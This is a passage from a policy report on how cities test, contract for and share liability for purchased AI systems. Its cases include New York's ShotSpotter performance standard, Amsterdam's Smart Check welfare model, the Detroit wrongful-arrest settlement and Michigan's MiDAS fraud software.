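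The detection rate is the share of real gunshots that produce an alert, and precision is the share of alerts that come from real gunshots. For example, if a district has 100 gunshots and 1,000 fireworks and car backfires in a month, and the system sends alerts for 90 of the gunshots and 100 of the other noises, its detection rate is 90 percent and its precision is 47 percent (90 out of 190). In a month with the same number of gunshots but 3,000 fireworks and backfires, the same system would send about 300 false alerts. Its detection rate would still be 90 percent, but its precision would fall to 23 percent.

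A pass mark for a gunshot alert system has to cover both missed shootings and false alerts, because a vendor can nearly always improve one figure by worsening the other. If reviewers forward every doubtful noise, for example, they will miss fewer shootings but send officers to more fireworks.

### What New York's contract counted

New York's police have used ShotSpotter since the city signed its first agreement in 2014. The 2021 renewal added a performance standard. The New York City Comptroller, an elected official who audits city agencies, examined that standard in the June 2024 *Audit Report on the New York City Police Department’s Oversight*. ShotSpotter had to detect 90 percent of outdoor gunfire in the areas it covered, excluding silenced weapons and small calibers, and locate each shot within 25 meters. If the company fell short in any borough in two months of a quarter, it owed the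 police a credit worth two weeks of that borough's fees, or about 15 percent of the borough's fees for the quarter.

The police enforced this standard. ShotSpotter fell below 90 percent in Manhattan in eight months of 2022, and the auditors confirmed that the police had deducted the credits for the second and third quarters. The company blamed noise, dense buildings and the type of construction in Harlem, and moved or replaced sensors. In the first half of 2023, ShotSpotter exceeded 90 percent in every borough.

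The promise did not cover false alerts. The score came from this formula:

> alerts sent ÷ (alerts sent + shootings the sensors missed + shootings that the company wrongly dismissed)

The formula counts every alert as a success, whether or not anyone fired a gun, so each false alert raises the score. In July 2022, ShotSpotter sent 95 alerts in Manhattan, missed seven shootings and wrongly dismissed 11 others, for a score of 84 percent. If it had also sent alerts for 67 car backfires, it would have scored exactly 90 percent and passed.

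The count of missed shootings is also doubtful, because the police rely on 911 calls and patrols to learn of them. SoundThinking (2025) argues that its system is valuable because more than 80 percent of gunfire can go unreported to 911. If so, most of the gunfire that the sensors miss also goes unreported, and the company's 94 percent "accuracy rate" for 2024 is too high by an unknown amount. A city could measure the detection rate directly by having officers safely fire test rounds at recorded places and times.

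The New York City Comptroller's *NYPD’s ShotSpotter Gunshot-Detection System* (2024) estimates precision by comparing alerts with police department records for eight months of 2022 and 2023. Officers confirmed a shooting after 8 to 20 percent of alerts, depending on the month. Confirmation could come from shell casings, video, a victim, a witness or a 911 call reporting a shooting. Over the eight months, 7,262 alerts had no confirmed shooting. The auditors chose one of the months because it had the lowest score under the contract, and they caution that their results do not extend to other periods.

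The alerts from June 2023 show why the two sides could not agree. Of 940 alerts, officers confirmed 122 as shootings (13 percent) and established that 47 were something else, such as firecrackers (5 percent). They could not tell what had caused the remaining 771. Precision was therefore somewhere between 13 percent, if all of those were false alarms, and 95 percent, if all were real gunshots whose casings somebody had picked up. Lander, the comptroller at the time, accurately said that 87 percent of alerts sent officers to loud noises that "don't turn out to be confirmed shootings". He then spoke of car backfires and construction noise, but the records do not establish those causes.

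The police replied that a lack of evidence does not prove that nobody fired a gun, that later investigation can confirm a shooting, and that the arrival of officers deters crime in any case. They did not track later confirmations, so nobody could check how many there were. They also said they were open to a better standard but that the auditors had not proposed one. A workable standard could use the recordings, which officers can already play on their phones. Each quarter, the department could draw 200 unconfirmed alerts at random and have independent sound experts classify them without knowing which ones the company had marked as gunfire.

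The auditors also found that officers spent about 427 hours in June 2023 on alerts that led to no confirmed shooting. Officers reached the scene 1 minute 38 seconds sooner after an alert than after a 911 call about outdoor gunfire, while the company had advertised a difference of five minutes. The police objected that the true gain would be larger because people hesitate before they call 911. Nobody called 911 about 33 of the 122 confirmed shootings that month. The system cost roughly $7.3 million a year, so if June was typical, the city was paying about $18,000 for each such shooting. Whether that is a good price depends on how many of those shootings had a victim, which the audit does not report.

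The auditors recommended that the city not renew the contract until the police had evaluated the system more thoroughly. The police answered that an evaluation before the renewal was not feasible, although nearly six months remained. In February 2025 the comptroller's office returned the renewal on procedural grounds. According to the New York City Comptroller's *Comptroller Lander Declines to Register ShotSpotter Contract Renewal* (2025), the new agreement included an extra one-year option that purchasing rules did not allow, and the audit played no part because the office may review only procedure at that stage. SoundThinking, the vendor, said that the police had asked for the option. It also called it "wholly incorrect" that the contract lacked performance standards and penalties, but the comptroller had made a narrower complaint, that false alerts carried no penalty.

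Less than two weeks later, SoundThinking announced a three-year renewal worth about $21.8 million, and described its obligation as the same 90 percent.

### Chicago's missing records

Chicago's police bought ShotSpotter in 2018 for $33 million over three years. The city used a contract that Louisville, Kentucky, had awarded after an RFP rather than holding its own competition. In December 2020, eight months before Chicago's contract was due to expire, the city extended it for two more years. The Chicago Office of Inspector General's *The Chicago Police Department’s Use of ShotSpotter Technology* (2021), published the following August, was the first official analysis of what the alerts led to.

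The inspector general, who investigates city departments, examined all 50,176 alerts to which the city sent police between January 2020 and May 2021. Officers recorded an outcome for 41,830 of them. They found evidence of a crime that probably involved a gun in 4,556 cases, which is 9.1 percent of all alerts and 10.9 percent of those with a recorded outcome. Some choices in the method favored a higher rate, such as counting every homicide as a gun crime. Keeping up to 8,379 alerts that the dispatch system had tagged as duplicates favored a lower one, but removing them all would raise the 9.1 percent to about 11 percent at most, which hardly affects the conclusion.

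The records could not support a firmer judgment. For 29,480 alerts, officers had entered a code that means only "other police service", which does not show whether they found nothing or found a neighbor who had heard shots. The office made no recommendations. PBS's *Chicago watchdog harshly criticizes ShotSpotter system* quotes the office as saying that the department's record-keeping was "obstructing a meaningful analysis" of the technology.

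SoundThinking's *Why the Chicago OIG Report is Misunderstood* replied that the data were incomplete and that the office had studied how the police used the tool, rather than the tool itself. Both points are fair. But the city had spent tens of millions of dollars without requiring anyone to keep the records needed to study the tool, and a contract could have required them from the first day.

The inspector general also found a harm that officer hours do not measure. Police had stopped 1,740 people in connection with specific alerts, and some officers' reports cited the general frequency of alerts in an area when explaining a stop. A system that produces many false alerts in one neighborhood can therefore make everyone who lives there look more suspicious.

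Chicago ended its ShotSpotter contract in 2024, and Mayor Brandon Johnson promised to look for a replacement. Nine vendors responded. Johnson has since credited the cancellation with faster police responses, citing a study that compared the six months before it with the six months after. The study left out responses to gunfire, and its author, Robert Vargas of the University of Chicago, told the council that "a single before and after comparison cannot carry that weight", according to ABC7 Chicago's *Chicago's search for ShotSpotter replacement stalls amid delays from Procurement Department* (2026). He added that the slower responses and extra deaths some had predicted had not occurred either. At the same hearing, an alderwoman asked what the city wanted the technology to do and whether anyone had proved that it could, questions an RFP should settle.

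On November 18, 2026, the Chicago City Council gave the city's chief procurement officer 30 days to choose a replacement for ShotSpotter or explain the delay (Lum, 2026, *Chicago City Council sets 30-day deadline for ShotSpotter replacement*). Two weeks later, Phoenix renewed its $6 million gunshot detection contract, although data on whether the technology works are still limited (Buchanan, 2026, *Phoenix renews $6M contract for controversial gunshot detection tech*).

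### San Antonio's pilots

San Antonio tried to learn such things before committing. Royall (2025), in *Cities Need a New Model for Incentivizing Responsible AI*, describes nearly 30 pilots that her city team ran over seven years. Each had a vendor partner and a fixed end date, and the team then made a recommendation to the city's leaders. The products included AI cameras, chatbots for residents and generative AI for purchasing staff.

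Many of the systems did not suit a city. Visual classification software had been trained on data from closed campuses in midwestern cities, and it often failed on San Antonio's streets. A vendor's benchmark could not have revealed this, because its data would have come from the same kind of campus. The team also found that the connections between vendors' products and other software were insecure and badly documented.

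Royall gives the broadest account of city pilots from someone who ran them, but in a short opinion article. She gives no error rates, does not name the vendors, and does not say how many of the products the city went on to buy. Other cities therefore cannot use the results, and a vendor whose cameras failed in San Antonio could offer them to Houston the next month. Even a one-page public summary of each pilot would fix much of this, and a city can secure the right to publish one in the pilot agreement.

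San Antonio had test results but lacked the leverage to make vendors accept requirements based on them. Royall wants governments to agree on common performance benchmarks and put them into cooperative contracts. She compares AI with water treatment chemicals and emergency equipment, which independent laboratories test against published standards before a city buys them. Existing public benchmarks for language models cover general abilities, not tasks such as writing a police report. A shared benchmark would save small cities the cost of designing tests, but they would still need to try products locally.

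### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam built its welfare model, Smart Check, largely by itself, so it held the model, the training data and every test result. Cities that buy their systems usually lack this access. The project cost about €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consulting firm Deloitte, according to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025).

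Smart Check scored each new welfare application on 15 characteristics, such as the applicant's assets and previous benefits, and flagged applications that seemed to need investigation. An investigator could then demand bank statements or visit the applicant's home. The city wanted fewer investigations, a higher share of them justified, and no bias against vulnerable groups. It trained the model on about 3,400 past investigations, more than half of which had been warranted. Caseworkers normally flagged only about 7 percent of people, so the training data was very unrepresentative.

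The team first ran the model on old applications, where its mistakes could not hurt anyone, and had experts recheck the ones it flagged. The team also measured how often its own caseworkers wrongly flagged people from each group, which cities rarely do.

Deciding what counted as bias was harder than measuring it. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, an analysis by an investigative newsroom, gives the first model's results on four common measures:

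| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all applicants that the model flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Share of all applicants that it flagged wrongly | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Share of applicants with nothing to investigate that it flagged | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Share of its flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |

Non-Dutch applicants fared worse on the first three measures, but Dutch applicants fared worse on the last because flags against them were more likely to be mistakes. When two groups differ in how often their applications need investigation, no realistic model can equalize all of these measures at once. A contract that only requires an "unbiased" system therefore sets no definite standard, and a vendor could choose whichever measure suits it.

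Amsterdam chose the measure in the second row, the share of all applicants in each group who would face a needless investigation, because it wanted to spread that burden evenly. By that measure, the first model was 30 percent more likely to wrongly flag people without Dutch citizenship, and almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people of non-Western nationality as those of Western nationality. Caseworkers, by contrast, more often wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals. The team then changed how much weight each past case carried in training, and most of the gap by nationality disappeared. In internal tests, the new model was also 20 percent more accurate than caseworkers.

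The city then used the model on nearly 1,600 real applications in 2023. It flagged more people than caseworkers had and was hardly better at finding applications that needed investigation. The bias had also reversed. The model now wrongly flagged women 22 percent more often than men, and Dutch applicants more often than others. Lighthouse Reports also found that parents fared worse than other applicants, a comparison the city had not made.

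Part of this is easy to explain. The training cases were so unrepresentative that the score at which the model flagged someone was probably too low, and the city could have raised it. The reversal is harder to explain, and chance may have contributed. If the model had wrongly flagged 200 people, for instance, a 22 percent difference would mean about 110 women and 90 men. A gap at least that large would appear about one time in six even if the pilot included equal numbers of men and women and the model was equally likely to wrongly flag either. A pilot of 1,600 people can show that a system flags too many people, but it may be too small to show whether the system is fair to each group.

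The project's manager wanted about 12 more months of testing, but Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official in charge of social affairs, stopped the pilot in November 2023. He later said he would have found it very difficult to justify an algorithm that contained "enormous bias". A council of welfare recipients and advocates had asked the city to drop the project in March 2022, arguing that screening everyone was disproportionate when only about 3 percent of applications were fraudulent. That objection was about whether the city should have such a system at all, so no test result could have answered it.

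Stopping was comparatively easy for Amsterdam because it owed no vendor for the remaining years of a contract and its staff could see that the results were bad. To be in the same position, a city that buys a similar model would need a contract that makes a payment depend on the live results and requires counts of right and wrong flags for each group. The vendor can supply those counts without revealing its model. Lighthouse Reports used a similar method when privacy law prevented Amsterdam from sharing applicants' records. The journalists designed the tests, and the city ran them and returned only totals. The journalists had to trust the city's figures, and the city could not fully reproduce some of its own earlier results, so a buyer that uses this method should also have an independent auditor rerun a sample.

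A system's good pre-pilot results can also stay on the public record after the pilot ends. *Researchworthiness*, the Smart Check entry in the Dutch government's Algorithm Register, marks the system as out of use but still describes it as fairer than the existing process and better than staff at choosing which applications to investigate. Amsterdam has gone back to using caseworkers, whose own bias its tests had measured, and has several times postponed a promised report on that bias.

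## Who pays when a purchased system causes harm

A system that passes its acceptance test will still make mistakes. A chatbot that answers 50,000 questions a year with a 1 percent error rate gives 500 wrong answers, and some of them will cost tenants money. The contract settles how the city and its vendor divide that cost, but it does not settle whom a tenant can sue, because the tenant never signed it. The tenant can still sue the city, however good its contract, or the vendor, however little it promised the city.

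### Whom a resident can sue

US law puts a different obstacle in front of each possible claim:

| Defendant | Main obstacle |
|---|---|
| City | A resident who claims a breach of the US Constitution must show that a city policy or custom caused the injury. State law often limits ordinary negligence claims. |
| State agency | States have immunity from most suits for damages unless they waive it or a court finds an exception. |
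| Individual official | Qualified immunity protects officials unless earlier law clearly forbade what they did. |
| Vendor | The resident must show that the company caused the harm and, for a constitutional claim, that it acted together with the government. |

Sometimes neither the city nor the vendor compensates the person harmed. If a chatbot gives a tenant the wrong deadline for rent assistance, state law may protect the city from a negligence claim. A claim against the vendor may also fail, because the tenant has no contract with it and courts are often reluctant to allow negligence suits over purely financial losses.

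### A wrongful arrest in Detroit

In January 2020, Detroit police arrested Robert Williams outside his home, in front of his wife and two young daughters, and held him for 30 hours over a theft he had not committed. The American Civil Liberties Union, which represented him, gives his side's account in *Williams v. City of Detroit*. After watches were stolen from a Shinola store in 2018, Detroit police sent a blurry still from the store's video to the Michigan State Police, whose facial recognition search returned Williams's expired driver's license photo as a possible match. Detroit police then put his picture in a photo lineup and showed it to a security contractor who had not been in the store that day and had only watched the same video. The detective who applied for a warrant left out facts that would have shown the magistrate how weak this evidence was.

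Williams sued the detective, the police chief and the city, but no software company. Detroit had bought its own facial recognition system from DataWorks for $1,045,843, according to Johnson and colleagues, but the state police had run the search that produced his photo. In June 2024 the city agreed to pay him $300,000, as White (2024) reported in *Facial recognition technology incorrectly flagged a man as a shoplifting suspect*. It also agreed to pay his lawyers.

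The ACLU's *Summary of Detroit Facial Recognition Settlement Agreement (Williams v. City of Detroit)* (2024) lists the new rules the city accepted in addition to paying money. A facial recognition lead, even with a lineup identification, can never be enough for an arrest warrant. Detectives must document independent evidence and get two supervisors to approve the request. Staff must also record how many other photos of the same person were in the database but failed to come up. This check is useful because a match is less convincing if the software picked out one photo of a man but missed three others of him. The police must audit every case since 2017 in which they used the technology to get a warrant, and a federal court can enforce the agreement for four years.

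These rules govern what police officers do with a match, not the software itself. The software's maker could fairly argue that it supplied a lead and the police treated it as proof. A vendor's promise to cover the city's losses would probably not have helped Detroit much, because such promises usually exclude harm from the customer's misuse.

### A secret score in Houston

Houston's school district, which is separate from the city government, lost control of a purchased system in a different way. Starting in 2011, it rated teachers partly on a score calculated by the software company SAS. SAS took the difference between the test-score growth of a teacher's students and the statewide average, then divided it by its standard error, a measure of statistical uncertainty. A score below −2 put the teacher in the lowest of five categories. The district aimed to keep no more than 15 percent of the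 teachers it rated ineffective.

SAS treated its calculations as trade secrets and would not show them to the teachers or the district. According to *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (S.D. Tex. 2017), the district admitted that it had never checked the scores or hired anyone to check them. It also would not promptly correct a mistake in one teacher's score. A correction meant paying SAS to rerun the analysis for the whole district, which could change every other teacher's result.

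The district argued that the Constitution did not entitle teachers to SAS's secrets. The judge agreed, but wrote that the proper remedy was to overturn the district's policy of using those secrets to make high-stakes employment decisions, while letting SAS keep them. He relied on an earlier case in which the government had dismissed air traffic controllers over drug tests after the urine samples had been destroyed, so the controllers could not have them retested.

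The judge let the teachers' claim about unfair procedure go forward without establishing that the scores were wrong. The judge dismissed their other claims, including the claim that the scores were an irrational way to judge teaching, because the Constitution allows governments to use "blunt tools". A government can therefore lawfully buy a crude measure and still be unable to fire anyone based on it.

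The teachers had sued only the district, and they wanted a court order to stop it from using the method, not money. In October 2017 the district settled, agreeing to stop using the method and to pay $237,000 of the union's legal fees, according to American School & University's *Houston district agrees not to use teacher evaluation method* (2017). The American Federation of Teachers, the national union, said that the district had no contractor willing or able to meet the court's standard. A vendor's promise to cover "damages" might not have covered the legal fees or the loss of the method. A city should therefore ask the vendor to cover legal fees, including the other side's, and to give a refund if a court forbids the use for which the city bought the product.

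### Michigan's fraud software

The costliest of these cases involves a state system, Michigan's MiDAS, which was used to detect unemployment fraud. Published figures on it conflict. Kim and Kesari put the price of the original contract at both $47 million and $52 million, and the number of people wrongly accused at both 34,000 and 40,000. Government Technology reported at least 20,000 people wrongly accused. Court records are a better guide to how the system worked and who was responsible for each part.

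MiDAS looked for discrepancies between employers' records and claimants' reports, then sent the claimant a questionnaire. According to a December 2020 opinion by the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan in *Cahoo v. Fast Enterprises LLC*, claimants had 10 days to answer online or 14 on paper, and the system treated silence as proof of deliberate fraud. It also found fraud when claimants chose certain multiple-choice answers, even if they denied any intent to deceive, because it had no way to judge intent. The judge called the system "by no means a marvel of artificial intelligence", since it only followed fixed rules called logic trees.

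One claimant, Patti Jo Cahoo, said she never saw the questionnaire in her online account. The agency demanded that she repay $7,095 in benefits, plus a penalty of four times that amount, $28,380. If people did not pay, the agency could take their tax refunds and part of their wages. It stopped making automatic fraud findings in August 2015.

The claimants' suit tested the state's immunity. Grant Bauserman had appealed on time against a demand for $19,910, but the agency took his tax refund anyway and only later found that he had been eligible for his benefits. In *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022), a majority of the Michigan Supreme Court held for the first time that people can claim money from the state for breaches of the Michigan constitution, unless the constitution leaves enforcement to another branch or the law already provides an adequate remedy. The vote was 4–3, according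 to Bloomberg Law's *Workers Can Sue Michigan Over Bogus Unemployment Fraud Findings* (2022), and the main dissent argued that only the legislature could create such a claim. Courts in other states may well side with the dissent.

The state settled for $20 million, and a court gave final approval in January 2024 (Michigan Department of Attorney General, *Class Action Settlement Approved by Court of Claims*, 2024). But because of a filing deadline, the class could include only people from whom the state had first collected money on or after March 9, 2015, although MiDAS had started in October 2013 (State of Michigan, 2022). More than 3,000 people could share the money, according to the claimants' lawyers (Pitt McGehee Palmer Bonanni & Rivers, *Bauserman Class Action Settlement Granted Final Approval*), which averages less than $6,700 each before legal fees. By every published count, most of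 the people MiDAS wrongly accused got nothing from this settlement, although in a separate case the state had agreed to suspend collection and review its fraud findings.

### When a vendor has to answer as well

Cahoo and other claimants also sued two companies in federal court. FAST Enterprises had supplied the software under a contract signed in August 2011. CSG Government Solutions, a consulting firm, had helped write the RFP and managed the project. Both replied that the agency had made the decisions, and they had evidence. An agency manager testified that the agency alone controlled the logic trees, and CSG had advised that an examiner should review each recommended decision.

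In 2021 the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan nevertheless refused to dismiss the claims. It asked whether the agency's unlawful acts were a foreseeable result of the company's work, even if the agency had the final say. CSG had helped write an RFP for software that could "automatically adjudicate all issue types without staff intervention". It had also urged the agency to change a culture in which staff were reluctant to find fraud. FAST had contracted to develop templates for the questionnaires and notices, and to make sure they met federal and state legal requirements for delivery. The judge found FAST's defense more compelling than CSG's because FAST may have had little influence over the agency's policies, but he thought the facts were too disputed to decide without a trial.

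The judge contrasted the two companies with a contractor in an earlier Michigan case, in which the court had dismissed the claim. That contractor had reported doctors who broke the rules of a monitoring program, as its contract required, and had no influence over the state's decision to suspend their licenses. A company that helps an agency design how it makes decisions is therefore more exposed to liability than one that only supplies information.

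Vendors, as private companies, also cannot claim the qualified immunity available to officials. FAST argued instead that it had followed the agency's instructions in good faith. The judge rejected this defense because Michigan law already required the agency to appoint representatives to examine claims, and software is not a representative. FAST also argued that it could not be liable because MiDAS is not a "person" under the civil rights law. The judge answered by quoting the line "MiDAS did not create itself" from a 2019 appeals court ruling about the agency's officials.

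In June 2023 the appeals court granted two agency supervisors qualified immunity, a defense the two companies could not use. According to the opinion in FindLaw's *Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc*, no earlier case had clearly forbidden notices like the ones these claimants received. The claims against the companies were still pending. The 2021 ruling had cleared the way for a trial but had not found either company liable. The trial court had already refused to let the case proceed as a class action, so only four people's losses were at stake.

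Congress could make such suits easier. The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would treat AI systems as products and let people injured by them sue the developers under federal law. Congress has not passed it, and it will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027. Such a law would matter most to people like the tenant with the wrong deadline, who may have no claim against anyone today.

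### Duties that stay with the government

A city can hire a company to do a task and can make the company reimburse it when the task goes wrong. It cannot give away the legal duty behind the task. The Supreme Court applied this principle to prisons in *West v. Atkins* (1988), holding that a state that hires a private doctor to treat prisoners still owes them adequate care. The duties most likely to matter for AI are these:

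- **Fair procedure.** Before a government takes away a job or a benefit in which someone has a legal right, it usually has to give notice and a real chance to respond. Houston owed this to its teachers although SAS calculated the scores.
- **Grounds for arrest.** Police need probable cause, and they cannot rely on a software company to have established it.
- **Equal treatment.** Federal disability rules, for example, forbid discrimination by a public body "directly or through contractual, licensing, or other arrangements".
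- **Decisions that a statute gives to officials.** Michigan's law on examining unemployment claims was one.

FAST's contract made it partly responsible for MiDAS's compliance with the law, but the state still had to answer to the claimants and paid the $20 million. The government can use a contract term like this to make a claim against the vendor afterward, but not to defend itself against the people who lost money.

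### "The city controls how the system is used"

Vendors commonly argue, as FAST and CSG did in court, that they should not be liable for how customers use their products. A vendor sells the same product to hundreds of customers and cannot see what each one does with it. It does not write the police department's warrant rules or decide how many teachers to dismiss. If it had to cover every customer's misuse, it would charge careful cities more to cover the cost of careless ones. Detroit's case supports this argument, since a competent investigation would have cleared Williams whatever the software returned.

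One argument for holding vendors responsible is that they influence how customers use their products. They choose the default settings, such as the 80 percent threshold in Amazon's face recognition software, and they train the staff. They also advertise savings that are possible only if employees stop checking the system's work. A vendor can fix a fault in the model once for all its customers, whereas no single city can fix it.

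The contract's wording can settle this argument in the vendor's favor. Many vendors accept responsibility only if the customer uses the product "in accordance with the documentation", which the vendor writes. Suppose the housing department buys a chatbot so that tenants can get answers at midnight without staff, but the manual requires staff to verify every answer before a tenant relies on it. The department's ordinary use of the chatbot would then violate the manual, and the vendor would owe nothing.

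A fairer division of liability starts with a contract that describes the system's intended use. The vendor then pays for harm that occurs when the city uses the system as described, and the city pays for harm that occurs when its staff break the written rules. The logs show which happened. The hardest cases fall in between, when a caseworker approves each recommendation but has stopped reading them. Both parties can foresee this, so it is reasonable to share the cost, and agreeing on the shares is much easier before anyone sues.

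### How the contract divides the bill

A **warranty** is a promise about the product, for instance that it meets the pass mark or complies with the law. If the promise proves false, the city can demand a repair, a refund or compensation even if no resident has sued. A **disclaimer** cancels such promises, often with the words "as is". Many contracts also state that the written document is the entire agreement, which usually means the city can't rely on what the salesperson said, though it can still rely on a FactSheet attached to the contract.

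An **indemnity** is one party's promise to cover the other's losses from specified claims, such as a lawsuit by a resident. A **liability cap** limits what one party can owe the other, and it normally limits the indemnity too unless the contract makes an exception. **Insurance** may determine whether the vendor can pay, but it does not change what the vendor owes. An indemnity covers only the city's losses, so if the city is immune and a court dismisses the resident's claim, the vendor may owe only the city's legal costs.

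Suppose a city pays $500,000 a year for software that screens benefit applications. The software wrongly cuts off 400 households, and the city settles with them for $10,000 each, or $4 million in total. The city's share depends on the vendor's promise and on the money behind it:

| Vendor's promise and means | Vendor's side pays | City pays |
|---|---|---|
| No indemnity for this kind of claim | $0 | $4 million |
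| Indemnity capped at one year's fees | $0.5 million | $3.5 million |
| Uncapped indemnity, but the vendor has only a $2 million insurance policy | $2 million | $2 million |
| The same policy, after $600,000 in legal defense costs that count against its limit | $1.4 million | $2.6 million |
| The same vendor, but the policy excludes the claim | $0 | $4 million |
| Uncapped indemnity from a vendor that can pay in full | $4 million | $0 |

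An uncapped promise to pay from a company with no money can be worth less than a capped promise from a rich one. If a well-funded competitor of the vendor with the $2 million policy offered a $3 million cap, the city could recover up to $1 million more under the competitor's terms.

A city can use the same figures to estimate what a higher cap on the vendor's liability is worth. If there is a 2 percent chance each year of a $4 million failure, a cap of one year's fees, or $500,000, leaves the city to cover the other $3.5 million, an average loss of $70,000 a year. A city could reasonably pay somewhat more than that to remove the cap, since it would also avoid the risk of a large loss in a single year. Nobody knows the true probability for a new product, but the calculation at least shows whether the vendor's price for a higher cap is absurd.

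A liability cap tied to fees gives the least protection for cheap tools. A cap of one year's fees would be $4,800 for a $400-a-month pilot and zero for a donated system like the one in New Orleans.

Vendors' standard terms tend to put most of the risk on the customer. Business terms for AI products commonly disclaim the accuracy of outputs, cap liability at the previous 12 months' fees, and indemnify the customer only against copyright and similar claims. That indemnity helps if a photographer sues over an image, but not if the system harms a tenant. Some terms also require the customer to indemnify the vendor, which state law often restricts cities from doing.

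In larger purchases, cities can negotiate who pays for harm. One purchasing specialist whom Johnson and colleagues interviewed described negotiating whether the vendor would cover the city if someone sued it for bias. The contract has to address that question explicitly. Kim and Kesari classed indemnification clauses as boilerplate in state contracts, which suggests that most contracts have one but that few of these clauses were written with biased algorithms in mind.

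### Insurance after January 2026

Cities usually require vendors to carry commercial general liability insurance, the standard policy for injuries to outsiders. In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office (ISO), which writes the standard policy forms for US insurers, introduced an exclusion for generative AI, according to the law firm Fenwick. One of three such forms, CG 40 47, removes cover for physical injuries, damaged property and what insurers call "personal and advertising injury" when the harm arises from generative AI, ISO's parent company, Verisk, told Carrier Management (2026). Insurers choose whether to add the forms, and an insurance-dispute lawyer told Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) that a growing number were filing with state regulators to use them.

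In these policies, "personal injury" typically includes false arrest, defamation and invasion of privacy, which are among the most likely claims against a police department. If an AI tool that drafts police reports invented a detail that led an officer to arrest someone, a vendor whose policy had this exclusion could have no general liability cover for the claim.

The exclusion applies only to generative AI, which produces text, images, audio or code. Independent Agent's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures* distinguishes generative AI from AI that processes data and makes decisions. Software that scores fraud risk or reads license plates therefore appears to fall outside the exclusion. Products that combine the two, such as a risk score with a written explanation from a language model, will be hard to classify.

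General liability insurance does not suit many AI failures, even without an AI exclusion. It covers bodily injuries, property damage and the personal injuries listed in the policy, so it would not normally pay a tenant who lost rent assistance because an AI system gave the wrong deadline. Covering that loss takes professional liability insurance, often called technology errors and omissions insurance, which covers financial losses from a faulty product or service. Fenwick expects AI insurance to develop as cyber insurance did, when insurers went from ordinary policies that did not address the risk to excluding it, and then to selling separate policies for it. Until separate AI policies are common, some vendors will have a gap in their coverage.

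A certificate of insurance usually shows the type of policy and its limit but not every exclusion, so it will not reveal the gap. A city should ask for the exclusions and require notice if they change at renewal. It should also check its own policy, or the rules of its insurance pool if it shares risk with other local governments, since either may use the same forms.

The vendor's insurance also has to last long enough, because errors and omissions policies usually pay only for claims made while the policy is in force, and lawsuits are slow. Bauserman and his fellow claimants sued in 2015 over a system that began in 2013, and the settlement money came in 2024. A city can require the vendor to keep its insurance for several years after the contract ends, and state in the contract that the indemnity continues for at least as long. The city also needs the vendor to report incidents promptly,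 because an insurer may refuse a late claim.

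## Public registers, records requests and trade secrets

A resident can sue, complain or lobby the council only after learning that the city uses a system. Residents have four main ways to find out:

| Source | What it shows | What it usually leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithm register, a public list of the automated systems a government uses | That a system exists, its purpose and often its vendor | Accuracy, cost, contract terms, and systems outside the register's definition |
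| Published contract | Price, length and the vendor's duties | How well the system works |
| Records request | Documents the city holds, such as emails and test results | Documents only the vendor holds, and passages it calls trade secrets |
| Notice to the person affected | That software played a part in one decision | How the system treats everyone else |

Publishing contracts helps least with the informal purchases that most need attention. Many of the terms of a cooperative contract are in another government's files, and there may be no contract to publish when a city accepts a free tool or a donation.

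People who don't suspect that software was involved will learn of it only if someone tells them. San Francisco tells staff who use generative AI to notify anyone it directly affects. New York City's register law has no such rule. The city's Department of Social Services uses a vendor's machine-learning tool on the records of Medicaid patients who received money from injury lawsuits. The tool identifies treatments related to the injury so that Medicaid can reclaim their cost. An employee checks the result before the department writes to the patient. A patient who knew that software had drafted the list might check it more carefully, but the law does not require the letter to mention it.

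### New York's Local Law 35

New York is one of the few cities that publish which algorithms their agencies use, according to Vital City's *AI and the City* (2026). Under Local Law 35, every agency must report the algorithmic tools it used in the past year. The report gives each tool's name, purpose, data and start date if known, how staff use the results, and any vendor's role, but the agency has to name the vendor only "when feasible".

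The law is Local Law 35 of 2022, although the city's latest report on the tools dates it to 2021. The data page for the City of New York's *Algorithmic Tools Compliance Report* gives 2022. The certificate attached to the New York City Council's *Local Law 35* (2022) shows that the council passed the bill on December 15, 2021, and that the mayor returned it unsigned on January 14, 2022, after 30 days in which he neither approved nor rejected it.

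The law requires a report only to the mayor and the council speaker, but the city's technology office, which compiles the report, also publishes it as a document and as open data.

The office breaks the law's definition into three tests, and a tool has to pass all of them:

1. **Data analysis.** The tool uses machine learning, AI, predictive analytics or a similar method. An online benefits form that applies eligibility rules from a state law fails this test.
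2. **Decision-making.** The tool makes decisions about policy or helps staff make and carry them out. A statistical study that managers read but do not use in operations fails.
3. **Public impact.** The decisions materially affect people's rights, liberties, benefits, safety or interests. A model that predicts which city vehicles will break down fails.

The benefits form shows a weakness in the definition, because fixed rules can harm as many people as a learning system can. Michigan's MiDAS, which wrongly accused thousands of people of fraud, ran on fixed rules, and a city agency could plausibly leave similar software off the list. But agencies apply the definition inconsistently. The public schools, for example, reported a tool that only averages teachers' observation scores using agreed weights.

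Agencies reported 31 tools in 2022, 46 in 2023, 55 in 2024 and 86 in 2025, according to the New York City Office of Technology & Innovation's *Agency Compliance Reporting of Algorithmic Tools* (2026). Of the 58 agencies that took part in 2025, 19 reported at least one tool and 39 reported none. The office testified in October 2024 that it was working with 45 agencies and had recently brought 24 more offices into the process, including the council, according to citymeetings.nyc's *Local Law 35 reporting on algorithmic tools* (2024). The council, which passed the reporting law, was not among the 58 agencies that took part in 2025.

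The growth partly reflects better reporting. Agencies began using 28 of the 86 tools in 2025. The other 58 are older, but the previous year's list had only 55 entries, so it must have omitted at least three. One newly reported tool, Google Translate, has been on the comptroller's website since 2014, but the comptroller's office joined the process only in 2025.

The total is also a poor measure of how much AI affects New Yorkers. The health department has the most entries, 17, but 13 are programs its laboratory uses to analyze genetic sequences. Several agencies listed Zoom captions or Adobe's image and video software. The police department reported three tools: facial recognition, a program that looks for patterns among crimes, and ShotSpotter.

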